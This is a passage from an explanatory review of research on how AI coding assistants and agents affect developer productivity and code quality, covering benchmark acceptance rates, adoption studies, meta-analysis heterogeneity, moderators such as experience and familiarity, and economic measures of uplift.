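| Reviewer acceptance | Share of changes that maintainers merge | Reviewers disagree, and some changes get no review |
| Defects | Bugs found in use, or warnings from a program that inspects the code | Bugs can take years to surface, and some warnings are false alarms |
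| Complexity | A score for how much branching and nesting a reader has to follow | The total rises as a program grows, even if the code stays clear |
| Ease of later change | Time another programmer needs to modify the code | Expensive to measure |

Engineers call ease of upkeep maintainability. The international standard ISO 25010 defines it as how effectively and efficiently people can modify a product to improve, correct or adapt it. Technical debt refers to shortcuts that save time now but make later changes harder.

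These measures can give conflicting results, and so can two measures of the same kind. In *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), programmers added a feature to an existing program, some with AI and some without. Of those using AI, 72% fixed a structural flaw in the program's search function, compared with 46% of the others. But 18% of AI users completely fixed an overly complex method (a named block of code), compared with 32% of the others. A study that checked for only one of these flaws could have found that either group did better, depending on the flaw.

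### Passing tests and passing review

AI companies often report how many issues a model can fix in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. Automatic tests grade each fix. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing which were AI-written. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so their decisions were far from consistent.

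METR's published averages imply that the maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI changes that passed the tests, which is 55% of the acceptance rate for human changes. METR therefore concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing changes, even after allowing for inconsistent reviews. Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem.

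The models got only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR stresses that better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR did not measure how long it would take to finish the rejected changes, so the acceptance rate can't be converted into hours. A maintainer might need two minutes to correct the style of one change but have to rewrite another from scratch.

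Other benchmarks also found a gap between passing tests and meeting a project's standards. *SWE-Gate* (2026) gave agents 303 repair tasks with requirements taken from real code reviews. Of 644 repairs that worked, 221 (34%) did not meet those requirements. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a company blog post, describes a benchmark that the AI company Cognition released that June. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, met maintainers' standards on 13.4% of the hardest tasks. That figure is not comparable with METR's, because Cognition selected those tasks for their difficulty.

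Tests written to check one particular change can also be too strict and reject other valid solutions, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*. METR looked for this problem in a small sample and found it in one of 27 issues.

Agents' changes do much better in everyday use. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which projects accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code. The developers could choose tasks that suited the agent and correct its work before and after submitting it. Some projects may also have accepted changes without checking them. Amplifying, a website that tracks agents' activity on GitHub, found no human reviewer for 54.5% of 268 merged agent pull requests in the summer of 2026. A high merge rate is therefore weak evidence of quality unless someone reviewed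 the changes.

### Faster for two months, more complex for longer

He et al. matched 806 GitHub projects that had added a Cursor configuration file between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that had not. Most were small, and half had three contributors or fewer. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare the two groups' monthly output and code quality up to August 2025.

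In the first month, projects using Cursor made 55% more commits than expected and added three to five times as many lines. The increase in commits fell to 14.5% in the second month. After that, He and colleagues found no significant gain in output, but warnings and complexity stayed higher.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), by three of the researchers behind the Cursor study, applies the same method to coding agents such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code. A project counted as an adopter from its first agent-written pull request. In 401 projects, agents were the first AI tool to leave a visible trace. Another 117 had already used an AI code editor such as Cursor. The table shows average changes after adoption in both studies, with asterisks marking statistically significant changes.

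| Outcome | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI tool visible | Agents after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | +36.3%* | +3.1% |
| Lines added | +28.6%* | +76.6%* | −6.3% |
| Warnings | +30.3%* | +17.7%* | +19.0% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | +7.9% | −0.9% |
| Complexity | +41.6%* | +34.9%* | +42.9%* |

Agents increased commits in projects that were new to AI but had little effect on commits in projects that had already used an AI editor. Code complexity rose in both groups. The estimated rise in warnings was about the same size in both, but the estimate for projects that had used an AI editor is too imprecise to rule out no change.

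Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects with AI editors had already made the easy gains. But those projects were also much more popular and may have reviewed changes more strictly. The group had only 73 comparison projects, and its code complexity was already significantly higher than expected two months before agents arrived. The researchers call such early differences concerning. The study included only projects with at least ten agent pull requests, which leaves out those that tried an agent once and then became inactive. This probably inflates the gains in output.

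### Did complexity cause the slowdown?

Larger programs usually have more warnings and more total complexity, so He and colleagues ran a second analysis that adjusted for changes in each project's size and recent history. In that analysis, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell from 42% to 9%. Most of the added complexity therefore seems to come from writing more code, which any fast-growing project would do. Because a 9% increase remained, the code itself also seems to have become somewhat harder to follow.

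The same analysis estimated how complexity affects later work:

change in lines added next month = (new complexity ÷ old complexity)^−0.718 − 1

Under the formula, doubling complexity reduces lines added by 39%. The paper gives 64.5%, apparently because of an inverted conversion. A 42% rise in complexity would reduce lines added by about 22%. That would be a loss of productivity if fewer lines meant less useful work, but a team that simplifies its code may also add fewer lines.

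A 22% fall is too small to explain why the early gains disappeared. In the same model, adopting Cursor multiplied lines added by 2.8, and complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel that. He et al. suspect that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and stopped using it. Output remained higher in months when developers edited Cursor's configuration files, and so were presumably still using it. But editing those files itself requires a commit, so this check is biased toward busy months.

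The study therefore gives good evidence that the average gain did not last in these projects, but much weaker evidence that poor code was the reason. Volunteers can drop a tool more easily than employees can, and companies may test code more strictly. Developers in the comparison projects may also have used AI privately, which would make Cursor's effects look smaller.

### More work for experienced maintainers?

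A project's average can hide a burden that falls on a few people. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) looked for such a burden in 2,755 open-source projects owned by Microsoft. They compared projects in five languages that Copilot's preview version supported, including Python and JavaScript, with projects in other languages such as C and Java. The data cover the year before and the year after the preview began in June 2021.

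Projects in the supported languages added 17.7% more lines of code and received 4.3% more pull requests. For a given number of pull requests, contributors also made 2.4% more commits after submitting them. Xu and colleagues call these commits rework and treat them as a sign of technical debt. The extra commits could also mean that reviewers asked for more improvements, in which case the merged code might be better.

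The researchers then divided 1,699 contributors into quarters by how many commits they had made before the preview. An asterisk again marks significant results.

| Contributors | Commits | Pull requests | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +43.5%* | +17.7%* | +1.0% |
| Second quarter | +11.8%* | +7.9% | +1.2% |
| Third quarter | −3.7% | +3.8% | −0.7% |
| Most active quarter | −19.3%* | +6.7% | +6.5% |

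Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped newcomers write more code, which experienced developers then had to review instead of writing their own. The claim in the paper's title holds only when output is measured in commits, because the most active contributors did not open fewer pull requests. These contributors also reviewed 6.5% more, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.086), although they did review work in significantly more projects.

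The extra reviews are too few to explain much of the fall in commits. The researchers estimate that each of these contributors reviewed about 10 more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits, so each extra review would have had to replace about 16 commits to explain the whole fall.

Regression to the mean may explain part of the pattern. People who were unusually busy one year tend to be less busy the next, and unusually quiet people tend to become busier. Researchers can remove this effect by subtracting the change among equally active people in the comparison group, but the paper's equations have no separate term for that change. Xu and colleagues also could not see who used Copilot. The study is only modest evidence that AI shifts work to reviewers, though the idea remains plausible and fits the longer reviews that Chen and Stratton found in companies.

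### When another programmer changes the code

Complexity scores and rework counts are indirect signs of upkeep. Borg's group measured it more directly by having different programmers modify the code. In the first stage, programmers added a feature to a recipe-finding web application of about 2,500 lines of Java. They produced 39 solutions with AI tools of late 2024, mainly Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and 37 without AI. In the second stage, 75 other programmers, nearly all professionals, each extended one of these solutions without AI. The researchers chose at random who received AI-assisted code.

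| Second-stage result | AI-assisted code | Other code | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to make the change | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 0.56 |
| Average code-quality score (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.24 |
| Median share of lines covered by tests | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

None of these differences is significant. The interval for the difference in time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so AI-assisted code could still take about a fifth longer to change. Borg and colleagues had aimed for 128 people in the second stage but had 75, which they acknowledge is too few to detect small effects reliably. About half of all participants took breaks, and the researchers often had to rely on participants' own estimates of how long they had worked.

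In a separate analysis, code scored slightly higher on quality, by 0.1 points, when its original author was a habitual AI user. The researchers tried to adjust for differences in Java skill, but people in the first stage mostly worked the way they preferred, so the comparison may partly reflect who chose to use AI. The lead author works for CodeScene, which sells the tool that produced the scores.

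Other controlled studies also found no harm to quality. Weber's small trial found no significant difference in code quality, and Borg and colleagues describe a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank in which Copilot users finished tasks 42.3% faster and wrote code with fewer bugs. These results are compatible with the rise in complexity that He and colleagues found, because a trial participant writes one small solution to a set task, while a project accumulates changes for months. AI-assisted code could be as easy to work with, line for line, and still take more work to maintain because there is more of it. In the first stage of Borg's study, four AI users each added more than 2,000 lines, while nobody working without AI added more than 660.

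### A gain that lasts ten months

An invented example shows how upkeep can cancel an early gain. Suppose AI saves 60 minutes when a developer writes a change, but reviewing the change takes 10 minutes longer. The code then needs 5 more minutes of upkeep each month than handwritten code would. The net saving in minutes is

net saving = 60 − 10 − 5 × months since the change

| Point in time | Extra review | Extra upkeep so far | Net saving |
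|---|---|---|---|
| Developer finishes writing | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Team merges the change | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| After 5 months | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| After 10 months | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| After 2 years | 10 | 120 | −70 |

If the change would have taken two hours by hand, a laboratory trial would correctly show that AI halved the time. Adding participants would make that estimate more precise, but it still would not include upkeep. METR's first trial included corrections after review, so it would have measured a saving of 50 minutes, but it too excluded work in later months. The break-even point also depends on how long people keep the code. A script deleted after a week needs little upkeep, so almost all the time saved remains, while a payment system may need upkeep for decades.

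For a team that keeps adding such changes, the upkeep builds up. Suppose it makes 20 a month. It saves 1,000 minutes on each month's new changes, but each earlier month's changes need 100 minutes of upkeep every month. In the eleventh month, upkeep takes as much time as the new changes save, and by the end of the twenty-first, it has cancelled out all the time saved since the start. A study that ended after six months would report a clear benefit. The gains in the Cursor projects He studied faded within about two months, much sooner than in this example, which is another reason to doubt that upkeep alone ended them.

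Nobody has reliably measured the five minutes in this example, and the true figure might be zero or negative. Borg's trial could not detect a difference that small. Studies that run for years could, but by the time they finish, developers will probably be using different tools.

Better tools could also reduce the time spent on upkeep. An agent might add missing tests, simplify old code or fix bugs that a person would otherwise have to trace. If the extra upkeep fell from 5 minutes a month to 2, the gain in the example would last 25 months instead of 10. But the same agent could help maintain handwritten code, so the break-even point comes later only if better tools narrow the difference in upkeep between AI-written and handwritten code.

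## Do experience, familiar code or newer tools explain the differences?

The usual explanations for the disagreement are that novices may gain more than experts, that AI may help less with code a developer already knows, and that the studies with poor results may have tested tools that have since improved. If so, experience, familiarity with the code and tool quality are moderators, meaning conditions that change the size or sign of an effect. Researchers can look for moderators by comparing studies, or by comparing people and tasks within one study. Comparisons within a study are more reliable because the measure, the tool and the period stay the same, but they need a lot of data, and few studies have enough.

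### An average with a very wide spread

The broadest comparison between studies is the meta-analysis by Maier and colleagues, which pools 16 effects from 14 productivity studies. Some of these studies measured minutes and others counted commits or lines of code, so the researchers first converted every result to a standardized effect:

standardized effect = (average with AI − average without AI) ÷ standard deviation

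The standard deviation describes how far individual results typically lie from the average. For completion times, the sign is reversed so that a positive effect always favors AI. A small correction for small samples then gives Hedges' g.

The pooled effect size (g) was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. If individual results follow a bell curve, the average programmer with AI would do better than about 63% of programmers without it.

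That interval covers only the uncertainty about the average. The effects themselves vary much more, which statisticians call heterogeneity. By Maier's estimate, about 99% of the variation among the 16 results reflects real differences between the studies, and chance accounts for the rest. The variance of the true effects was 0.22, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.47, larger than the average effect itself. This makes it possible to estimate where the true effect in a new study would probably fall:

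prediction interval ≈ 0.33 ± 1.96 × √(0.22 + 0.13²), or about −0.6 to 1.3

The 0.13 is the standard error of the average. With so few studies, the interval should be somewhat wider. On the same assumptions, AI would reduce productivity in about a quarter of settings. The average is therefore compatible with a slowdown in one trial and a large speedup in another, but it is little help in predicting either.

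### Laboratories, companies and open source

Maier and colleagues tested six moderators, and only the study's setting made a significant difference (p = 0.005), accounting for about 36% of the heterogeneity. The last two columns of the table come from their list of studies.

| Setting | Effects | Average g | Effects based on time | Effects with higher risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | 0.73 | 7 | 7 |
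| Company | 4 | 0.19 | 1 | 2 |
| Open source | 5 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

The averages for companies and open source do not differ significantly from zero. Maier and colleagues suggest that simplified laboratory tasks exaggerate the gains developers get in everyday work. That is plausible, but the rows differ in more than setting. All seven laboratory effects measured time, while seven of the other nine measured output. The laboratory effects also all had a higher risk of bias. For five of them, the same people worked both with and without AI, and such studies often failed to allow for what participants had learned in the first half. Across all settings, the higher-risk effects averaged 0.50 and the lower-risk effects 0.08 (p = 0.089). Sixteen effects are too few to determine how much of the gap comes from the setting, the measure or the bias.

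The categories are also loose. Maier and colleagues counted the Google trial as a company study, although its engineers did a set task under controlled conditions, much as they would in a laboratory trial.

Standardizing the effects may have widened the gap further. Suppose AI cuts the average time for a task from 100 minutes to 80. The standardized effect is 1.0 if the standard deviation is 20 minutes, but 0.25 if it is 80 minutes. People doing one short exercise probably differ less from each other than open-source projects differ in their number of commits. For some non-randomized studies, the researchers also had to use a standard deviation that included lasting differences between projects, which they acknowledge makes the effects look smaller. An average near zero on this scale therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI barely changed output. One of the studies behind the open-source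 average of 0.01, Yeverechyahu's comparison of Python and R packages, found 28% to 40% more commits.

The choice of outcome also mattered. Maier and colleagues used the results for commits from the trials at Microsoft and Accenture, although the headline result was for pull requests. In the pooled results of those field trials, commits rose about half as much as pull requests.

Smaller studies tended to report larger effects (p < 0.001). One possible reason is that small studies with disappointing results were never published, though a standard check for missing studies found none. Small studies may also have used easier tasks.

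Results should vary widely even within one setting. If the setting explains 36% of the variance, a variance of about 0.14 remains, so the true effects in laboratory studies could plausibly range from about 0 to 1.5.

Wittig and colleagues considered it infeasible to pool effect sizes because the studies measure and report productivity in so many ways. They recorded which conditions researchers had discussed as possible influences on their results. Only 15 of 27 studies discussed any. Those 15 studies covered 44 conditions in total, but Becker's group alone discussed 21 of them, and 38 appeared in just one study.

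Maier and colleagues had planned to compare types of task and underlying AI models, but they found no workable way to group the tasks, and several studies did not name the exact model. Their meta-analysis therefore couldn't test two of the most likely explanations for the spread in results.

### Why two famous trials can't identify the cause

Many writers instead compare the best-known results directly. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a review, compares the gains in the early trials with METR's slowdown and concludes that expertise, the novelty of the task and the maturity of the codebase change the size and even the sign of the effect. All three differ between Peng's trial and METR's first trial, but almost everything else differs too.

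| | Peng and colleagues | Becker and colleagues (METR) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Freelancers hired for the exercise | Regular contributors to the projects |
| Code | A new program | Projects averaging 1.1 million lines |
| Task | One set exercise with visible tests | Issues the developers had chosen |
| Tool | Copilot autocomplete, 2022 | Mainly Cursor with chat and an agent, 2025 |
| End of the measured time | First version to pass the tests | After corrections from review |
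| Pay | More for finishing sooner | By the hour |

Any of these differences, alone or combined, could explain the gap between the two trials. Some may work in opposite directions. METR's developers had newer tools, so if coding assistants improved between 2022 and 2025, the other differences have to explain more than the whole gap.

A trial could isolate one moderator by changing only that. To study familiarity, for example, researchers could ask each developer to work on her own project and on someone else's, and allow AI on a random half of the tasks in each. They would then calculate

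effect of familiarity = change in time on her own project − change in time on the other project

Testing whether a factor such as experience changes the effect of AI tools takes a much larger trial than measuring the average effect. To compare the effect in two groups, each with half the tasks, researchers would need about four times as many tasks for the same precision, or nearly 1,000 in a trial like METR's first. None of the trials described so far ran such a test, so the evidence on each factor comes from subgroups, small experiments and comparisons between unlike studies.

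### Professional experience

The idea that novices gain most is very common in this literature. *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* (2026) is one of several papers that cite Peng's trial as showing this, but the difference in that trial fell just short of statistical significance. The differences between junior and senior users were not significant at Google or in the three-company trial either. Studies without random assignment contradict each other. At Ant Group, only programmers with a year's experience or less gained significantly, while Daniotti's team found that senior developers gained and early-career developers did not.

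Wittig and colleagues found the same disagreement in their review. Junior developers appeared to benefit more in most of the studies that discussed experience. Some studies found smaller gains for senior developers, others found no significant effect or a loss, and one found that only experienced people benefited.

The meta-analysis includes a test of experience (p = 0.138), but it can't show whether experience explains the differences. Maier and colleagues counted everyone who worked in a company or contributed to an open-source project as experienced. All the company and open-source effects fall into one group, so the test mostly repeats the comparison between laboratories and everywhere else.

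"Experience" has several meanings, which may be why the results conflict. It can mean years of programming, rank, recent output or time with an employer. Cui's team used time with the employer for one of their comparisons at Microsoft. By that measure, someone who has programmed for 20 years but joined last month counts as new. If Copilot helps her more than her colleagues, that may be because she does not yet know the company's code.

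### Familiar and unfamiliar code

The most direct evidence on familiarity comes from METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers more on tasks they knew well. If familiarity caused the slowdown, AI should save time for people working with unfamiliar code. Two small experiments gave programmers unfamiliar code, and their results differ.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that saw their code and could produce complete, correct answers. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks. Completion times with and without AI did not differ significantly (p = 0.391).

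The time limit may have hidden part of a gain. Everyone with AI finished both tasks, but four of the 26 people without it did not finish within the 35-minute limit. The trial was also too small to detect a moderate effect reliably. An effect of 0.33, Maier's overall average, would have reached significance only about one time in five. An effect of 0.73, the laboratory average, would have done so about three times in four, so the result is some evidence against a gain that large.

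Participants' goals may explain some of the lost time. Of the 25 AI users with usable recordings in Shen and Tamkin's study, 21 asked for explanations and only 16 asked for code, although they were told to finish as fast as possible. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions. The four people who let the assistant write everything took 19.5 minutes on average, while four who kept asking it to find or check errors took 31. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for help with errors may have been struggling already. The AI group also scored lower on a quiz about Trio afterwards (p = 0.01), so any time they saved might be lost on later tasks.

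A pilot with 20 people had found a large time saving (p = 0.03). Its recordings showed people without AI getting stuck on ordinary Python syntax, such as string formatting, rather than on Trio. The researchers added syntax hints for the main trial, and the saving was no longer significant. The pilot was small enough that chance could explain the change, but if the hints were responsible, AI had saved time mainly by supplying syntax people had forgotten, and a few lines of instructions removed most of that advantage.

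Commercial bias probably doesn't explain this result. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants and had earlier estimated from observational data that AI can speed up some tasks by 80%.

The other experiment found a clearer gain. In *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness*, Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues (2025) asked ten students to add two similar features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines. The students built one feature without Copilot and then the other with it. The first part of a feature took them an average of 21 minutes without Copilot and 14 with it, or 35% less time (p = 0.04). In the half hour allowed for each feature, their code passed an average of 4.2 of 13 tests without Copilot and 6.3 with it.

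All ten students used Copilot second, when they knew the application better. The researchers varied which feature came first, but that doesn't remove the benefit of practice. If the students would have been 20% faster the second time anyway, Copilot's own saving would be about 19%.

In the recordings, web searches fell from 14% of the students' time to 2% with Copilot, and writing code fell from 30% to 20%. Writing prompts and reading the replies took up 27%. One reason familiarity with the code could reduce the benefit is that a long-time maintainer would not need to make the searches that an assistant's answers replace.

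Familiarity with the code plausibly explains part of the slowdown METR found. The engineers in Google's trial had not worked on its code before, and AI probably saved them time. But Shen and Tamkin's result suggests that unfamiliar material doesn't guarantee a large gain. Neither Google's trial nor Shen and Tamkin's experiment included people who already knew the code, so neither can show how much familiarity matters.

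### Old codebases and hard tasks

The projects in METR's first trial were large and old as well as familiar to the developers. Separating the effects of these conditions requires many projects measured in the same way, and a research group at Stanford University has such data. *Will AI Replace Software Engineers?* (Denisov-Blanch, 2025) presents the group's estimates, which are based on the code histories of more than 600 companies. The group scores each commit with a model that imitates a panel of 10 to 15 experts, which should make the results less sensitive to the number of commits or lines of code. The table shows the estimated productivity gains from AI.

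| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New projects | 30% to 40% | 10% to 15% |
| Existing projects | 15% to 20% | 0% to 10% |

The slides give slightly different ranges in different places, and the table covers both. On these figures, task difficulty matters at least as much as project age. The programming language also seemed to matter. In popular languages such as Python and Java, gains were 20% to 25% on simple tasks and 10% to 15% on complex ones. In less common languages such as COBOL and Haskell, gains were at most 5%, and complex tasks could take longer with AI. Maier and colleagues found no significant difference between Python and other languages (p = 0.514), but their comparison grouped popular and rare languages together.

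These figures are rough. Denisov-Blanch calls them "orientative guidelines", they come from a talk, and the data on project age and task difficulty end in early 2025. Companies also volunteer for the research, connecting their code repositories and AI usage data in return for a productivity analysis from Stanford University. This offer probably attracts firms that are particularly interested in AI. Within those firms, teams that start new projects may differ from teams that maintain old ones.

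The estimates also depend on how studies treat rework, meaning changes to recently written code. In another talk, *Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity?* (2025), Denisov-Blanch estimated that subtracting rework and bug fixes reduced an apparent 30% to 40% rise in output to 15% to 20%. At one company, pull requests rose by 14% after it adopted AI, but rework grew to 2.6 times its earlier level, and useful output, by the group's measure, rose by only 1%. Two studies of the same people, code and tools at that company could have reached very different conclusions by using different measures.

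A large codebase could reduce the gain because a model can't process all of it at once, and irrelevant code may mislead the model. Denisov-Blanch cites tests from early 2025 in which most models lost more than half their performance when given 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of text, though GPT-4o lost only about 30%. The chart of gains falling as codebases grow is only an illustration, and newer models may handle long inputs better.

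Wittig and colleagues found three other studies that linked more complex work to smaller benefits from AI. But how complex a task is depends partly on what the developer knows. *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* describes earlier research that distinguished two ways of using an assistant: acceleration, where programmers already know what they want to write and the tool saves them typing, and exploration, where they use it to find out what their options are. The same bug fix might be acceleration for a maintainer and exploration for a newcomer, so it is hard to sort the tasks in published studies by type.

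### Practice with the tool

If a lack of practice explains the less favorable studies, developers' results should improve as they gain experience. In Wittig's review, experience with AI tools had no effect in some studies and mostly a positive effect in others. METR's first trial could not determine whether practice helps, because its two most practiced Cursor users had opposite results.

People new to the tools did well in other trials. Peng's freelancers learned about Copilot from a one-minute video, and eight of the ten students in Shihab's experiment had never used it before. So lack of practice can't by itself explain a slowdown, at least on short tasks. Agents may need more practice than autocomplete, since the user has to decide what to delegate, how to describe it and when to give up.

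Comparing frequent users with occasional ones is likely to exaggerate the value of practice, because people who benefit from a tool have more reason to keep using it. Comparisons between teams have the same problem. Denisov-Blanch reports that the gap in gains from AI between teams at the upper and lower quartiles grew from 4.8 percentage points in April 2023 to 19 in July 2025, and attributes the increase to some teams mastering AI. But the better tools of 2025 might also have suited some teams' code more than others'.

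How people use a tool may matter more than how long they have used it. In Shihab's experiment, the less successful students spent more of their coding time pasting code straight from the chat window. Pasting might have caused their poor results, or it might be a sign that they were already struggling. The same uncertainty applies to the different ways people used the assistant in Shen and Tamkin's trial.

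### Newer tools

Maier and colleagues found no sign that gains grew as models improved. When they added studies to their average one at a time in order of publication, from 2022 to 2025, it settled at about 0.33. They suggest that the underlying model's power may not be what most affects productivity.

Their running average would be slow to show an improvement. If 12 early effects averaged 0.3 and four later ones averaged 0.6, it would rise only to 0.375, even though the gain had doubled. Publication order is also a poor guide to the age of the tools. Xu's study of Microsoft's open-source projects appeared in 2025 but covers Copilot's 2021 preview version. Only two of the 16 effects come from Cursor, and both come from studies of open-source projects, where the average effect was lowest. If newer tools helped more but researchers tested them on harder work, the average could stay flat.

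Studies that compare tools using one method provide better evidence. Demirer and colleagues estimated much larger increases in commits from agents than from autocomplete, although different people used them. For developers who returned for METR's second trial, the estimated effect changed from a slowdown to a speedup, but METR considers the later figure unreliable. The strongest evidence that a tool's generation matters comes from METR's 2026 pilot, in which the newer of two models saved people 45% of their time, though the pilot covered only one task.

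Models have improved a great deal since the trials of early 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measured models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In March 2025, while METR's first productivity trial was running, the longest time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

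A longer time horizon can turn a slowdown into a speedup even if the developer, the code and the task stay the same. Suppose a developer tries an agent first and does the task by hand if it fails. On average, she will need

expected time = time to instruct and check + (1 − chance of success) × time by hand

The table assumes that instructing the agent and checking its work take 40 minutes, and that she does other work while it runs. The chances of success are invented.

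| Time by hand | Older model succeeds | Expected time | Newer model succeeds | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 70 minutes (17% more) | 90% | 46 minutes (23% less) |
| 4 hours | 10% | 256 minutes (7% more) | 80% | 88 minutes (63% less) |

A four-hour task would probably take longer to check than a one-hour task, which would reduce the saving. The chance of success also has to be measured by her own project's standards. METR found that maintainers would reject many AI-written fixes that pass automatic tests, so a time horizon measured with such tests overstates how much work she could hand over without making corrections.

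Progress has also been uneven. METR's update included tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on these. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A developer maintaining software can check a bug fix by running the program, but she has to use judgment to decide whether a new feature is worth the upkeep. A trial with the tools of late 2026 might therefore find that they save a lot of time on bug fixes but little on decisions about features, even with the developers and projects that METR studied in 2025.

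## How does the choice of tasks change the measured gain?

AI speeds up some tasks far more than others, and people tend to do more of the tasks it speeds up. Researchers can measure the speedup on the tasks people did before they had AI or on the tasks they do now. The speedup is usually larger on current tasks, and the gain in the value of the work usually falls between the two speedups. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) defines these three quantities and explains why they differ.

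### Three measures of one working day

Both authors are economists at METR. They use "uplift" for the factor by which AI raises productivity:

uplift on old tasks = hours the pre-AI tasks take by hand ÷ hours they would take with AI

uplift on new tasks = hours today's tasks would take by hand ÷ hours they take with AI

uplift in value = value of a day's work with AI ÷ value of a day's work without it

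"New tasks" means everything a person does in a day once AI is available, including work she still does by hand.

Suppose a worker has an eight-hour day and two kinds of task, A and B, which each take an hour by hand. Before AI, she does six A and two B. AI then makes B ten times faster but doesn't help with A. What she does with the saved time depends on what the tasks are worth, so suppose that

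value = A^0.75 × B^0.25

Under this formula, the best split is always three-quarters of the day on A and a quarter on B, however fast she does either. So she still does six A tasks, but now finishes twenty B tasks in the other two hours.

| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 8 hours ÷ 6.2 hours | 1.29 |
| Value | (20 ÷ 2)^0.25 | 1.78 |
| New tasks | 26 hours ÷ 8 hours | 3.25 |

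All three figures are correct. A manager can use the 1.29 to estimate how much sooner the team could finish its existing workload, or the 1.78 to estimate how much more the worker now achieves in a day. The 3.25 is how much longer she would need to reproduce her current output by hand, which she would never choose to do.

The three measures are similar when AI helps only a little. In an example from METR, an engineer divides her day equally between documents and pull requests, and AI speeds up only the pull requests. If AI doubles her speed on them, the uplift is 1.33 on old tasks, 1.41 in value and 1.5 on new tasks. If it makes her five times as fast, the figures are 1.67, 2.24 and 3. The choice of tasks therefore matters more in studies of agents than in studies of early autocomplete.

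### Why value lies in between

Cunningham and Whitfill show that, under certain assumptions,

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

With AI, the worker in the example could have kept her old mix of tasks and done 1.29 times as much of each. If she chose a different mix, it must be worth at least 1.29 times her old output. Without AI, she could have finished 1/3.25 of the new mix in eight hours. She did six A and two B instead, so those must have been worth at least as much as that fraction, and her new output can't be worth more than 3.25 times her old output.

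The argument comes from research on the cost of living, and METR traces it to the economist Konüs in 1924. When beef becomes more expensive, people buy more chicken. The rise in the price of last year's shopping basket (a Laspeyres index) then exaggerates how much worse off they are, because they no longer buy that basket, while the rise in the price of this year's basket (a Paasche index) understates it. In Cunningham and Whitfill's version, a person spends hours instead of money, and the price of a task is the time it takes.

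Where value falls between the two limits depends on the elasticity of substitution, here meaning how easily more B can make up for less A. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives the formula

uplift in value = [(1 − s) + s × β^(ε − 1)]^(1/(ε − 1))

where s is the share of time that the sped-up task took before AI, β is its speedup and ε is the elasticity. (At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes β^s.) The table applies it to the same worker, who always starts with six A and two B.

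| Elasticity | Daily tasks with AI | Old tasks | Value | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (B can't replace A) | 7.7 A, 2.6 B | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 7.2 A, 7.6 B | 1.29 | 1.45 | 1.86 |
| 1 | 6 A, 20 B | 1.29 | 1.78 | 3.25 |
| 2 (B easily replaces A) | 1.8 A, 61.5 B | 1.29 | 3.25 | 7.92 |

A trial on old tasks would measure 1.29 in every row, even though the gain in value ranges from 29% to 225%. Cunningham notes that researchers could estimate the elasticity if they knew how people divided their time before and after getting AI. The time this worker spends on B falls from two hours to about 15 minutes in the top row but rises to more than six hours in the bottom row. The best-known trials recorded the time spent on separate tasks or the number of pull requests, which isn't enough for this calculation.

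### Tasks worth doing only because they are cheap

The gap between value and uplift on new tasks is widest for what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them much quicker. Cunningham imagines using ChatGPT to spend five minutes a day on literature reviews that would have taken eight hours by hand. He would seem to be doing 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, but his choices show only that the reviews are worth more than five minutes of his time, because he does them with ChatGPT, and less than eight hours, because he did not do them by hand.

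One author had a similar experience with personal apps. He had decided that earlier tools didn't save enough effort to make the apps worth building, so he started only when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Work that would once have taken months now took minutes, yet he and his co-author call the gain in value modest.

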